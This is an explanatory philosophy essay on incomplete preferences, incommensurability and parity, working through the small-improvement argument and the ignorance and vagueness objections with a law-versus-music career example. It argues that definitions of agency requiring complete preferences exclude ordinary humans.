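# Incommensurable values, parity and whether human agents have complete preferences

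## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Decision theory, the study of how agents choose, usually describes an agent by its preferences between options. The standard theory assumes that these preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a person has to choose between a career in law, which would pay better, and a career in music, which would be more fulfilling. After long thought, she prefers neither. She is not indifferent either, because a slightly higher salary at the law firm would not settle the matter. If that describes her correctly, her preferences are incomplete.

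The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) use it to introduce options that seem neither better nor worse than one another, nor equally good. Philosophers have mostly discussed such options as a problem about value and rational choice, but they also matter to the question of what an agent is. Some definitions count a thing as goal-directed only if it can rank any two options. These definitions seem to exclude a person who can't rank the two careers, even though she pursues goals every day.

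### The argument in steps

Let "definition D" stand for any definition of a goal-directed agent that includes such a requirement. The argument against D then runs:

1. Ordinary adult humans are paradigm goal-directed agents, cases so clear that a definition of agency ought to include them.
2. Ordinary adult humans have stable preference gaps: pairs of options between which they have no preference and are not indifferent, and which stay that way over time, with fuller information and after reflection.
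3. Definition D counts something as a goal-directed agent only if its preferences are complete.
4. So definition D misclassifies ordinary adult humans.

The conclusion follows if "preference" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3 and both premises cover the same options. Either condition could fail. For example, someone could define preferences so that people have gaps in them, while the defender of D defines them so that gaps are impossible.

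Premise 1 is a constraint on definitions, much as any good definition of "bird" must include sparrows, so an experiment alone could not establish it. But it also needs evidence that people with gaps in their preferences still pursue their goals competently. If gaps regularly wrecked people's plans, a defender of D could reply that humans are goal-directed only in the parts of their lives where their preferences are complete.

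Premise 2 needs the most support. Logically, a single gap is enough, since completeness is a claim about every pair of options. In practice, few people would give up a useful definition because of one odd pair, and no one would do so because of a moment's hesitation. The premise needs a convincing case of a gap, grounds for rejecting the rival explanations (she may know too little about the two careers), and measurements showing that people have such gaps and keep them.

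Premise 3 has to be checked against the definitions authors actually give. Economists' definitions often seem to support it. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) observe that economists often define "rationality" as completeness plus transitivity, and they cite the first definition in a standard graduate textbook by Mas-Colell and co-authors. But a definition of rationality is not necessarily a definition of agency. An author who thinks that people pursue goals without being fully rational can consistently accept premises 1 and 2, and premise 3 is false of that author's view.

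A related distinction is between describing how people choose and prescribing how they should choose. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, point out that completeness means something different in each project. Premise 2 is descriptive, so even a sound proof that people ought to have complete preferences would not refute it. Such a proof might, however, encourage a defender of D to say that the definition was only ever about ideal agents.

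### Preference, indifference and the gap between them

The definition of "preference" can settle the question regardless of the evidence. On one definition, common in economics, preferences are whatever an observer can infer from choices. The woman must eventually do something, and if she joins the law firm, an observer who treats each choice as a preference will record that she preferred law. Defined this way, preferences have almost no gaps. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, contrast this with a psychological approach, which starts from the agent's attitudes and derives choices from them. They argue that it is natural to allow for occasional indecisiveness on the psychological approach.

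The argument needs the psychological reading. From here on, "preference" means an attitude. The person would rather have one option than the other, all things considered, and her choices are evidence of this attitude but not the attitude itself. Cailloux and Destercke offer a version that an experimenter could test. Roughly, a person prefers one option if she reports an intuitive attraction to it that survives both a reasonable stretch of time and irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. This test makes incompleteness rather easy to find. A person who firmly preferred law in March and just as firmly preferred music in June would fail it, even though she never lacked a preference. Premise 2 requires a narrower kind of incompleteness, in which the lack of preference itself persists.

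The formal vocabulary is short. Write $A \succsim B$ for "she likes A at least as much as B". Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, gives the standard definitions, which come to this:

- She prefers A to B if $A \succsim B$ holds and $B \succsim A$ does not.
- She is indifferent if both hold.
- She has a preference gap if neither holds.

Completeness requires that the last case never arise. Indifference is a definite ranking that puts two options exactly level, so any improvement to one of them, however slight, makes her prefer it. Someone indifferent between two identical banknotes will take the one with a penny added. The woman choosing a career does not respond this way to a small raise. The small-improvement test, the usual way of looking for gaps in preferences, is based on this difference.

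Transitivity is a separate requirement. It says that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. A person can satisfy it and still have gaps in her preferences, because gaps do not carry over from pair to pair. She may have a gap between the better-paid law job and music, and another between music and the original law job, while preferring the better-paid law job to the original one. This pattern is coherent, though it would not be if she were indifferent in the first two comparisons.

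### Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Aumann

Doubts about completeness are as old as the modern theory. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. They showed that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, a single utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. But in a passage that Nielsen and Rigotti use as an epigraph, they allowed that it might be "more realistic" to admit cases where a person can neither say which of two options she prefers nor call them equally desirable. They thought a mathematical theory would still be possible with what they called a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they found this more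 complicated and less satisfactory and did not pursue it.

Eighteen years later, the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume complete preferences (Aumann 1962, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*). One of his examples is a person who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, reverses that preference when the odds are reversed, and will not name an exact break-even point in between. He also mentioned decisions so hypothetical that the person will never face them. Such decisions are weaker evidence against D, because a defender of D can restrict the requirement to options the agent might really face, whereas gaps between careers or hot drinks are harder to exclude this way.

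Aumann gave up the two-way link between preference and utility along with completeness. In his theory, if an agent prefers A to B, then A has the higher utility, but A can have the higher utility without the agent preferring it. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds under a stronger version of one assumption, or when a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences, as in the example below.

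### The unanimity model

Representing the gaps in an agent's preferences requires more than one utility function. In the unanimity model, an agent prefers one option to another only if every utility function in a set ranks them that way. Suppose the woman scores each career on the two things she cares about, income and fulfilment, using open-ended scales where higher is better. Law scores 8 for income and 4 for fulfilment, and music scores 4 for income and 8 for fulfilment. She has no exact view of how to weigh income against fulfilment, but the most weight she finds reasonable for either is 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for the other. "Law+" is the same legal career with its income score raised to 8.5.

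| Option | Income | Fulfilment | Total at 0.7/0.3 | Total at 0.3/0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Music | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Law+ | 8.5 | 4 | 7.15 | 5.35 |

Law scores 6.8 and music 5.2 on the first weighting, and the scores are reversed on the second. Because the two weightings rank the options differently, she has a gap between law and music. Law+ scores higher than law on both weightings, so she prefers law+ to law. But she still has a gap between law+ and music, because law+ scores 7.15 to music's 5.2 on the first weighting and 5.35 to music's 6.8 on the second.

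A big enough raise would make her prefer law. On the weighting that favours fulfilment, a legal career with income score $x$ totals $0.3x + 2.8$, which exceeds music's 6.8 only when $x$ is above about 13.3. She prefers music when law's income score is below about 5.7, since even the weighting that favours income then ranks music higher. Between those two figures she has no preference. A person with a single weighting of 0.5 each is indifferent between law and music, because both total exactly 6, and she prefers law+ to music because law+ totals 6.25.

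Dubra and colleagues worked out when a set of utility functions can represent a person's preferences in this way. For lotteries $p$ and $q$ their rule is

$$p \succsim q \text{ if and only if } E_p(u) \ge E_q(u) \text{ for every } u \in U,$$

where $E_p(u)$ is the expected value of the utility function $u$ under lottery $p$, and $U$ is the set. (The rule allows ties: she strictly prefers $p$ if no function in the set ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher.) They proved that such a set exists exactly when the preferences, besides being transitive, meet two conditions, given a mild technical restriction on the prizes. Independence requires that mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Continuity requires that if she likes each lottery in one sequence at least as much as its counterpart in another, the same holds for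 the lotteries that the two sequences approach. These are close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's own conditions with completeness struck out, so dropping completeness costs the theory its single utility function and not much else.

They also determined how far the set of weightings is unique. In the career example, adding every weighting between 0.3 and 0.7 would change none of her preferences, because an option that scores higher than another at both 0.3 and 0.7 also scores higher at every weighting between them. Adding a weighting of 0.8 for income would change some of her preferences, and her gap would then begin at an income score of 5 instead of 5.7.

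The same example shows why Aumann's single function could not do this. A weighting of 0.5 each, the average of her two weightings, respects every preference she has, including her preference for law+ over law. But it also ranks law+ above music, where she has no preference, and an observer cannot tell from the function which of its rankings are hers. This was Dubra and colleagues' main complaint about the earlier approach. Nielsen and Rigotti nevertheless present the many-utilities rule as Aumann's theory. The label is partly fair, since he was the first to do without completeness in this setting, although the full representation came later.

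A gap can also come from beliefs. Bewley's 1986 discussion paper, *Knightian Decision Theory*, kept one utility function but allowed more than one probability distribution. In Nielsen and Rigotti's summary, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution she takes seriously. The person choosing between careers could instead be offered two bets, one paying 8 if it rains tomorrow and 4 if it does not, the other paying the reverse. If she can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7, the bets give the same totals as the careers in the table. A good forecast would close the gap between the bets, but no forecast tells her how much fulfilment should count. Nielsen and Rigotti's example is a person who cannot choose an insurance policy, and who may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill or how much risk she can tolerate.

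None of this determines what a person in a gap will do. Bewley added a separate assumption, called inertia, that she accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. A practising lawyer or musician with the preferences in the table would therefore stay in her current career. A weaker constraint is that she chooses a maximal option, meaning that she prefers no other available option to it. Offered law, law+ and music, she may then take law+ or music, but never law. This constraint still permits some odd choices, such as a third career that scores 5.5 on both counts. She has a gap between it and each of law and music, so it is maximal among the three. But no weighting ranks it first, and a coin toss between law and music is worth 6 on either weighting, which is more than the third career. Evren allows for preferences of this pattern, and also studies a stricter rule of choice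 that would exclude the third career.

The model shows that gaps in preferences are mathematically coherent, but not that people have them. Premise 2 requires only that people have such gaps, and the model should not be read as a description of how people think. People do not always respect independence, and, as Cailloux and Destercke note, experiments have long suggested that they do not always act as expected utility theory requires, even where completeness is not in question.

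### "Incommensurable" and "incomparable"

Philosophers who write about such cases differ in how they use two words. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) calls what philosophers have meant by "incommensurable" a "jumble of loosely related ideas". The word's oldest sense is mathematical. The Pythagoreans found that the ratio between the side and the diagonal of a regular pentagon cannot be expressed in whole numbers.

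In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz called two options incommensurable when it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value" (as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He used "incomparable" to mean the same thing. Ruth Chang, in her introduction to a 1997 collection of essays, reserved "incommensurable" for items that cannot be measured precisely on a common scale of units, and "incomparable" for items that cannot be compared at all. Options that are incommensurable in Chang's sense may still be easy to rank. For example, one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Incommensurability in this sense therefore does not support premise 2, since a person can have complete preferences over things she cannot measure.

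| Word | Raz | Chang | From here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | Neither option is better and they are not equally good | No common scale of units measures both | Raz's sense |
| Incomparable | The same as "incommensurable" | No positive value relation holds between them | Chang's sense |

Andersson and Hsieh also adopt this combination. As Chang explains it, a positive value relation affirms something about how two items stand to each other, so "better than" is positive but "not better than" is not. Most writers have assumed that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only positive relations between comparable options, an assumption Chang named the trichotomy thesis. If it is true, "incommensurable" and "incomparable" apply to the same cases. Chang rejects it, holding that options can be comparable in a fourth way, by being on a par.

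Every comparison needs a respect in which the items are compared, which Chang called a covering value and Andersson and Hsieh call a covering consideration. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, but the question of which is better has no clear meaning if no respect is given. Law is better than music for income and worse for fulfilment, and both comparisons are easy. The difficulty arises only in comparing them as careers. Sometimes the consideration does not apply to the items at all, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue. Philosophers call this noncomparability, and it has no bearing on choice.

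Incommensurability, incomparability and parity all concern how good options are, while a preference gap concerns a person's preferences. A person may lack a preference between two careers even though one is better for her, or firmly prefer one even though neither is better. Raz's example, as he told it, is about the value of the careers, but premise 2 is about the person choosing between them.

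## Finding a candidate gap with the small-improvement test

Philosophers look for gaps, in value or in preference, by slightly improving one of two options and seeing whether the improved version now beats the other. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, named this the small-improvement argument and judged it the strongest existing argument that some options are incomparable. As a test of a particular person's preferences, it has four steps:

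1. Choose a covering consideration and keep to it throughout.
2. Find two options, A and B, such that she prefers neither.
3. Improve A slightly to make A+, and confirm that she prefers A+ to A.
4. Ask whether she prefers A+ to B.

If she does not prefer A+ to B, she was not indifferent between A and B, and the pair is a candidate gap. It is only a candidate, because she may know too little about the options, or it may be vague which of them is better. If she does prefer A+ to B, the test is inconclusive, because she may have been indifferent between A and B, or the improvement may have been big enough to overcome a gap. To look for a gap in value, the tester asks at each step which option is better instead of which one she prefers.

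Chang's example is a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in until neither seems better. An extra $1,000 in salary makes the legal career slightly better than it was, but does not seem to make it better than the philosophical one. By contrast, Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, imagine someone who finds similar jobs at two law firms, Smith and Partners and Jones and Partners, equally appealing. Two additional holidays at Smith and Partners would be enough to make it the better choice.

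The covering consideration in these examples is goodness as a career. Chang allows it to be a list of whatever matters in a career, such as the salary, how interesting the work is and how much time it leaves for family, rather than a single quantity. But the list has to stay the same throughout the test. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner objected that the extra $1,000 makes the legal career better only as a legal career, so the consideration changes partway through. Chang replied that the test also works when both careers are legal careers. If neither public interest law nor corporate law is the better legal career, an extra $1,000 for the public interest lawyer need not make hers the better one.

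Step 3 matters because more of a good thing can make the whole worse. Chang gives the example of a life with so much pleasure that it becomes unbalanced.

### Why the result rules out indifference

Suppose that she is indifferent between A and B, and that she prefers A+ to A.

- She likes A+ at least as much as A, and A at least as much as B. By transitivity, she likes A+ at least as much as B.
- If she also liked B at least as much as A+, then, since she likes A at least as much as B, she would like A at least as much as A+. But she prefers A+ to A, so this is impossible.
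- She therefore prefers A+ to B.

She did not prefer A+ to B in step 4, so she is not indifferent between A and B. She also doesn't prefer either of them to the other (step 2), so the only remaining possibility is a gap in her preferences.

The proof assumes that "likes at least as much as" is transitive, but it needs only one consequence of this, which decision theorists call PI-transitivity (for "preference" and "indifference"):

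$$\text{if } A^+ \succ A \text{ and } A \sim B, \text{ then } A^+ \succ B,$$

where $\succ$ means "she prefers" and $\sim$ means "she is indifferent". Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, proved that the argument is valid exactly when her preferences among the three options satisfy this condition.

The argument about value needs the same assumption. In a later paper, Chang instead used a substitution principle, on which either of two equally good items can replace the other in any comparison. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that this principle entails PI-transitivity. Messerli and Reuter wrote "equally good" as an equals sign and swapped one option for the other, which they thought avoided the need for transitivity. Raleigh objects that the logic of the equals sign covers only identical things. Two equally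 good careers are not identical, so the logic of identity doesn't settle whether one can replace the other in every comparison.

The change to A need not be an improvement. If the tester makes A slightly worse and she still doesn't prefer B to the worsened A, a matching condition rules out indifference between A and B. Van Hees and colleagues add neutral changes, which leave an option exactly as good as before. Their music lover has no preference between Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009 and a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde*. She is indifferent between the first and second Amsterdam concerts, but she prefers the second to the opera because Dylan sang one especially bleak song there. If indifference is transitive, she can't be indifferent between the first concert and the opera, because she would then be indifferent between the second concert and the opera too.

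In many cases she has no preference between B and A or between B and A+. If indifference is transitive, she can't be indifferent in both comparisons, because she would then also be indifferent between A and A+, and she prefers A+ to A. So at least one of the two pairs is a preference gap. The test doesn't show which one, but the claim that people have preference gaps only requires one.

### From Savage to Raz

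The statistician Leonard Savage used a small improvement to define indifference. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, noted that a person who chooses one act over another may not prefer it, since she may regard the two as equivalent. If so, adding an arbitrarily small bonus to either act should lead her to choose that act. Savage did not discuss there what to conclude if a small bonus does not decide her choice. A few pages later he considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable, which might do justice to "introspective sensations of indecision or vacillation". He guessed that this would prove "a blind alley", but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter.

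The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the argument to R. Duncan Luce, who published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Chang and Raleigh instead credit the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, whose 1974 article "The Good and the True" describes a woman who has no preference between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, yet she does not prefer $1,500 to her virtue. In a passage that Raleigh quotes, de Sousa wrote that he would "prefer to say that the alternatives considered are incomparable", rather than call her indifferent in both comparisons and conclude that her indifference is not transitive.

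These versions are all about preferences, whereas Raz's, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is about value. If the lawyer's career in his example were exactly as good as the clarinettist's, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, which seems wrong. Chang's law and philosophy example is also about value, and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the argument to the strength of conflicting moral requirements. Only the versions about preferences bear directly on whether people have preference gaps, and even among these, de Sousa's example is about an imaginary woman.

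Raz also gave a general criterion, under which two valuable options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one but not better than the other. The third option need not be a version of either, and no one has to be able to choose it. A slightly improved law career is just an example that is easy to construct.

### What "failure of transitivity" means

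Raz summed up his criterion in a sentence that Messerli and Reuter quote: "The test of incommensurability is failure of transitivity." The woman's preferences in the test are coherent, though this sentence is easily read as saying otherwise. They would be incoherent if she preferred law to music, music to teaching and teaching to law. But among law, law+ and music, she has only one preference, for law+ over law, and it takes at least two to violate transitivity.

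Her preferences violate a different condition, negative transitivity: if she does not prefer X to Y, and does not prefer Y to Z, then she does not prefer X to Z. She does not prefer law+ to music, or music to law, but she does prefer law+ to law. Messerli and Reuter identify the condition correctly in a footnote, but elsewhere they describe anyone who accepts the three judgements as reasoning intransitively, which makes the violation sound more serious than it is.

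Negative transitivity often fails when a comparison depends on more than one dimension. Suppose one rectangle is "bigger all round" than another only if it is both longer and wider. A rectangle 5 long and 3 wide is not bigger all round than one 2 long and 6 wide, which is not bigger all round than one 4 long and 2 wide. But the first is bigger all round than the third. "Bigger all round" is still transitive, and so are the preferences in the unanimity model, which have the same structure.

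Negative transitivity can look like a basic rule of reasoning because, when preferences are complete, not preferring X to Y is the same as liking Y at least as much as X. The condition is then ordinary transitivity in reverse. If some pairs are gaps, someone can fail to prefer X to Y without liking Y at least as much as X. Treating a failure of negative transitivity as irrational in itself therefore assumes that there are no gaps.

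### How large the improvement should be

Savage saw a difficulty with his test for indifference: the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. The search for gaps has the same difficulty. If the improvement is too slight, an indifferent person may not notice that it should decide the choice, and the tester will report a gap where there is none. If it is too large, it will win over a person who does have a gap, and the tester will miss the gap.

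The career example shows both errors. Law starts with an income score of 8. The woman whose weight for income ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 has a gap between law and music. Another woman weighs income and fulfilment equally and is indifferent, since both careers total 6. Suppose she cannot detect a difference of less than 0.1 between two totals.

| Law's income score after the raise | Woman with a gap | Indifferent woman | Result |
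|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | No preference | Law totals 6.05, so she notices no difference | The tester wrongly finds a gap in both |
| 8.5 (law+) | No preference | Law totals 6.25, so she prefers it | The tester finds the gap and the indifference |
| 14 | Prefers law on every weighting | Law totals 9, so she prefers it | The tester misses the gap |

Step 3 partly protects against a raise that is too small, since she has to prefer the better-paid law job to the original. But the two law jobs differ only in salary, so it is easy to see that 8.1 is more than 8. She may still overlook the same raise when she compares the whole legal career with a musical one.

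Varying the size of the change is safer. The tester raises law's income score until the person prefers law, then lowers it until she prefers music, and notes the range where she prefers neither. For the woman with a gap, this range runs from about 5.7 to 13.3, or 7.6 points. For the indifferent woman, it runs only from 7.8 to 8.2, because she cannot detect very small differences. A wide range is much better evidence of a gap than a single small raise that fails to make the person prefer law, though someone who is merely unsure of her preferences might also have a wide range.

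No single size of improvement works for everyone. Messerli and Reuter imagine two people choosing between law and art. Steve chooses law once it comes with two additional holidays, while Sandra needs six. Offering four would reveal Sandra's gap but miss Steve's, because he would already choose law.

The test cannot detect a gap so narrow that any change would close it. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, handles this case by stipulation. It requires a gap to persist through at least some small worsenings of one option, and it treats a pair that any worsening would separate as a case of indifference. This makes very little difference to the search for gaps, since a person with such a narrow gap would behave just like an indifferent one.

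### A version without particular cases

The arguments so far depend on judgements about particular pairs, and a sceptic can always say that those judgements are mistaken. Chang therefore offers an abstract version, which relies on the general claim that if one career is worse than a very different one, adding one dollar to its salary cannot make it better than the other. A person can find this plausible without having any two careers in mind. Chang compares such a person to a philistine who has never looked at paintings but knows enough about them to think that some improvements would be too slight to make one painting more beautiful than another.

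Take a musical career and a series of legal careers that differ only in salary, each paying a dollar more than the one before. At the bottom of the series the pay is so poor that the legal career is worse than the musical one, and at the top it is so good that the legal career is better. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If every legal career in the series were either worse or better than the musical one, then at some point a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one. The general claim excludes this, so at least one legal career, L, is neither worse nor better.
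2. Suppose L and the musical career are equally good. Then L plus fifty cents is better than the musical career, and L minus fifty cents is worse.
3. Those two careers differ by one dollar, so a single dollar would again make the difference between worse and better. The general claim excludes this as well, so L and the musical career are not equally good.

L is therefore neither better than the musical career, nor worse, nor equally good. The argument requires only some pairs of options to allow such a series.

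The abstract version improves on the single-pair version because it doesn't require anyone to judge that a particular lawyer's career is neither better nor worse than a particular musician's. But the general claim is false for anyone who weighs income against fulfilment exactly. For the woman with equal weights, the careers are equally good at exactly one salary, and a change of fifty cents either way makes one of them better. Someone who believes that careers have exact values will say the same about value, so the abstract version is unlikely to persuade them, although it shows how much their belief commits them to. The general claim also resembles the premise of a sorites, the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Chang denies that the argument is a sorites, but the resemblance is one reason to consider vagueness as a rival explanation.

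The abstract version is also less useful for studying people. It implies only that L is somewhere in the series, but a tester needs a particular pair of options to offer someone.

### Do the premises support each other?

Gustafsson and Espinoza (2010), in *Conflicting Reasons in the Small-Improvement Argument*, raised a subtler objection to the version of the argument that denies that rationality requires complete preferences. The two main premises of this version are that a rational person can have the pattern of preferences found in the test, and that rationality requires PI-transitivity. They granted that there may be reasons to believe each premise, but argued that these reasons conflict and so do not support believing both together.

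In this pattern, a person prefers A+ to A, has no preference between A and B, and does not prefer A+ to B. She may or may not be indifferent between A and B. If she is, the pattern violates PI-transitivity. So if the pattern seems rational whether or not she is indifferent, that is also some reason to doubt PI-transitivity.

Erik Carlson's reply, *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), argues that modifying one premise avoids the conflict. If he is right, Gustafsson and Espinoza found a fault in how philosophers had stated the argument, and a repaired version can still count against completeness.

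Raleigh raises a related problem that rewording can't remove. A person with this pattern of preferences violates completeness, PI-transitivity or both, but the pattern doesn't determine which. If we assume completeness, the woman must be indifferent between law and music because she prefers neither, and PI-transitivity fails because she doesn't prefer law+ to music. De Sousa recognized this reading in 1974 but simply preferred the one on which completeness fails. Rejecting PI-transitivity doesn't commit the woman to circular preferences. Van Hees and colleagues show that the pattern is always compatible with a complete ranking in which no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start.

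Raleigh has "weak intuitions" in favour of keeping transitivity, but he thinks philosophers need independent arguments for this choice. The usual defence of transitivity is the money-pump argument, in which a trader gets someone with intransitive preferences to pay for something she could have kept for free. Raleigh notes that these arguments assume completeness, so they cannot show whether to give up completeness or transitivity.

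The objection limits what the test can prove, but it weakens the argument about agency less than the argument about rationality. If a definition of a goal-directed agent requires preferences to be both complete and transitive, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory does, a person with the pattern fails to meet it on either reading. The reversed argument helps only a defender whose definition requires completeness but not transitivity. That defender has to say that the woman is indifferent between law and music, even though a raise she would gladly accept does not make her prefer the career it is added to. The word "indifferent" can be used this way, but it then no longer means that she ranks the two careers exactly level.

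## Ruling out ignorance and vagueness

The small-improvement test identifies only a possible gap, because two other explanations fit the same judgements. The woman may not know which career is better, or it may be vague which is better, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On either explanation, "better", "worse" and "equally good" could still be the only ways two careers can compare.

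### Ignorance

Donald Regan raised the possibility of ignorance against Raz in 1989. Careers as different as law and music are hard to compare, so a person who judges that neither is better may be mistaken, and perhaps she should conclude only that she is uncertain. According to *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022), Regan later argued from the requirements of practical reason that any two things are comparable in G. E. Moore's sense of "good".

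The woman's answers in the test cannot settle this. Suppose income deserves an exact weight in judging careers, but she knows only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and calls a career better only when she is sure. She will then give the same answers as the woman with a gap at every salary, declining to rank the careers over the same range. A range that wide shows that she isn't just overlooking small differences, but it doesn't rule out an exact weight that she doesn't know.

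Chang replies with a case where ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a warm, soothing jasmine tea. She judges that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the original but not better than the coffee. The comparison concerns only how the drinks taste to her, and she has first-person authority about that, meaning that her sincere judgement normally settles it. A sceptic would have to say that either one drink tastes better to her or they taste equally good, but that even she could never find out which.

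Chang grants that this authority has limits, since an extra grain of sugar might make the tea sweeter without the drinker noticing. Chang answers that coffee and tea differ in ways anyone can taste. But two drinks can taste very different and still taste almost equally good. The reply therefore works better against a large hidden difference in how good they taste than against a small one. A small difference would not help the sceptic much, though, because a noticeable improvement to the tea should then be enough to make it taste better than the coffee.

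Jeff McMahan suggested a more practical difficulty to Chang. By the time the drinker gets to the tea, her memory of the coffee is fading, and going back for more sips doesn't help, because she never has both tastes before her at once. McMahan said this had happened to him with whiskies. Chang therefore changed the example to two dresses, one blue and one red, which a person can see side by side. This removes most of the reliance on memory. The original example also contains a partial check, since the drinker has to remember the first jasmine to judge the more fragrant one better. If her memory is good enough for that, it is less likely to be the whole reason she can't rank the tea against the coffee. The check is only partial because two teas are easier to compare than a tea and a coffee.

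A sceptic can accept all this and still say that careers are different, because nobody has first-person authority over which career is better. Chang's second example is therefore a committee that has to decide whether one philosopher, Aye, has shown more talent than another, Bea, in her writings to date. The members don't have to predict anything. They study the work in detail, collect opinions from around the world, scrutinise the letters of recommendation and discuss it all, and they conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang says they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not merely a lack of evidence that one candidate is better.

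The committee has ruled out ignorance about the candidates. But if Aye is more original and Bea is clearer, the members might still not know how much originality should count against clarity, and they could not learn this by reading more of either's work. Their evidence is also consistent with the two being almost equally talented. To rule that out, they would have to finish the small-improvement test by imagining that Aye had published one more good article and asking whether her record would then be better than Bea's.

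Chang also asks the sceptic to explain the error. Judgements that neither option is better are very common, and if they are all false, something must be systematically misleading people. One suggestion is that people assume that if no one can discover which option is better, then neither is. Chang answers that people like the committee members have positive evidence, so they don't need that assumption. This answer depends on how much their evidence shows. Another explanation is that people often say "neither is better" when they mean "I can't tell which is better". That probably accounts for some of the judgements, but not for those of people who understand the distinction and still insist that neither is better.

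In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Chang returns to the extra dollar of salary. She doubts that there is always a precise truth about whether it makes one career better than another, even if there is such a truth about baldness. This is an appeal to plausibility, not a proof. Together, the replies make ignorance unattractive as an explanation of all cases, but they do not rule it out in any particular case about careers.

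Whether the woman's ignorance undermines premise 2, that ordinary adults have stable preference gaps, depends on what she does not know. If she lacks ordinary facts, such as the hours that lawyers work, she may form a preference once she learns them, in which case her gap was not stable. If she does not know how much income matters, and nobody can find out, she may never form a preference. Her preferences would then have a lasting gap even though there is a complete truth about which career is better.

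But this kind of ignorance need not produce a gap. Suppose she thinks every weighting from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely to be correct, and prefers whichever career has the higher expected total. The average weighting is 0.5, so she ranks the careers as someone with that single weighting would. She is indifferent between law and music, and prefers law+, the legal career with the raise, to music. Ignorance about value produces the pattern found in the test only if she is also unable to assign definite probabilities to the weightings, or unwilling to base her preferences on those probabilities.

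She might instead have a preference without knowing it, in which case there is no gap. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, think this is the usual explanation, and that people who report a gap have confused having no preference with having none they know of. They reach this view through a general argument about words like "more" and "better", in which they rely on vagueness to explain why the opposite view is so tempting.

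### What it would mean for "better" to be vague

A vague word has borderline cases. If Herbert has only a little hair left, it may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that he is bald. According to supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that Kit Fine set out in 1975, there are many acceptable ways of making "bald" precise, called sharpenings, each with its own exact cut-off. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if false on every sharpening, and borderline otherwise.

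"Better career" could be vague in the same way. The two weightings in the career example, and all those between them, would then be different ways of making "better" precise:

| Weight on income | Law and music | Law+ and music |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Music is better | Music is better |
| 0.48 | Music is better | Law+ is better |
| 0.5 | Equally good | Law+ is better |
| 0.7 | Law is better | Law+ is better |

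It is borderline whether law is better than music, and also borderline whether law+ is, even though law+ is definitely better than law. So the small-improvement test cannot distinguish vagueness from incommensurability by itself. Someone who says that law+ is "not better" than music may mean only that it is not *definitely* better. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) raises a similar suspicion about Chang's further argument that such options are comparable after all.

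### Broome's argument

The philosopher John Broome has argued since the 1990s that incommensurability is nothing but vagueness. He holds one option fixed and compares it with a graded series of others. In the career example, music stays fixed while the legal careers range from very badly paid to very well paid. The best-paid legal careers are definitely better than music and the worst-paid are definitely worse, so the dispute is about those in between.

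Broome's 2022 chapter distinguishes two things that might be there. In "soft incommensurateness", it is borderline which option is better. In "hard incommensurateness", definitely neither is better and definitely they are not equally good. The hard kind is Raz's incommensurability with "definitely" added. Since everyone agrees that "better" has some borderline cases, people who believe in a hard zone will usually expect its edges to be vague. With some invented figures, their picture would look like this:

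| Law's income score | Is law better than music? | Is music better than law? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 14 | Definitely | Definitely not |
| 12 to 14 | Borderline | Definitely not |
| 7 to 12 (hard zone) | Definitely not | Definitely not |
| 5 to 7 | Definitely not | Borderline |
| Below 5 | Definitely not | Definitely |

Between 12 and 14, music is definitely not better than law, but it is borderline whether law is better than music. Between 5 and 7, the same holds with music and law swapped.

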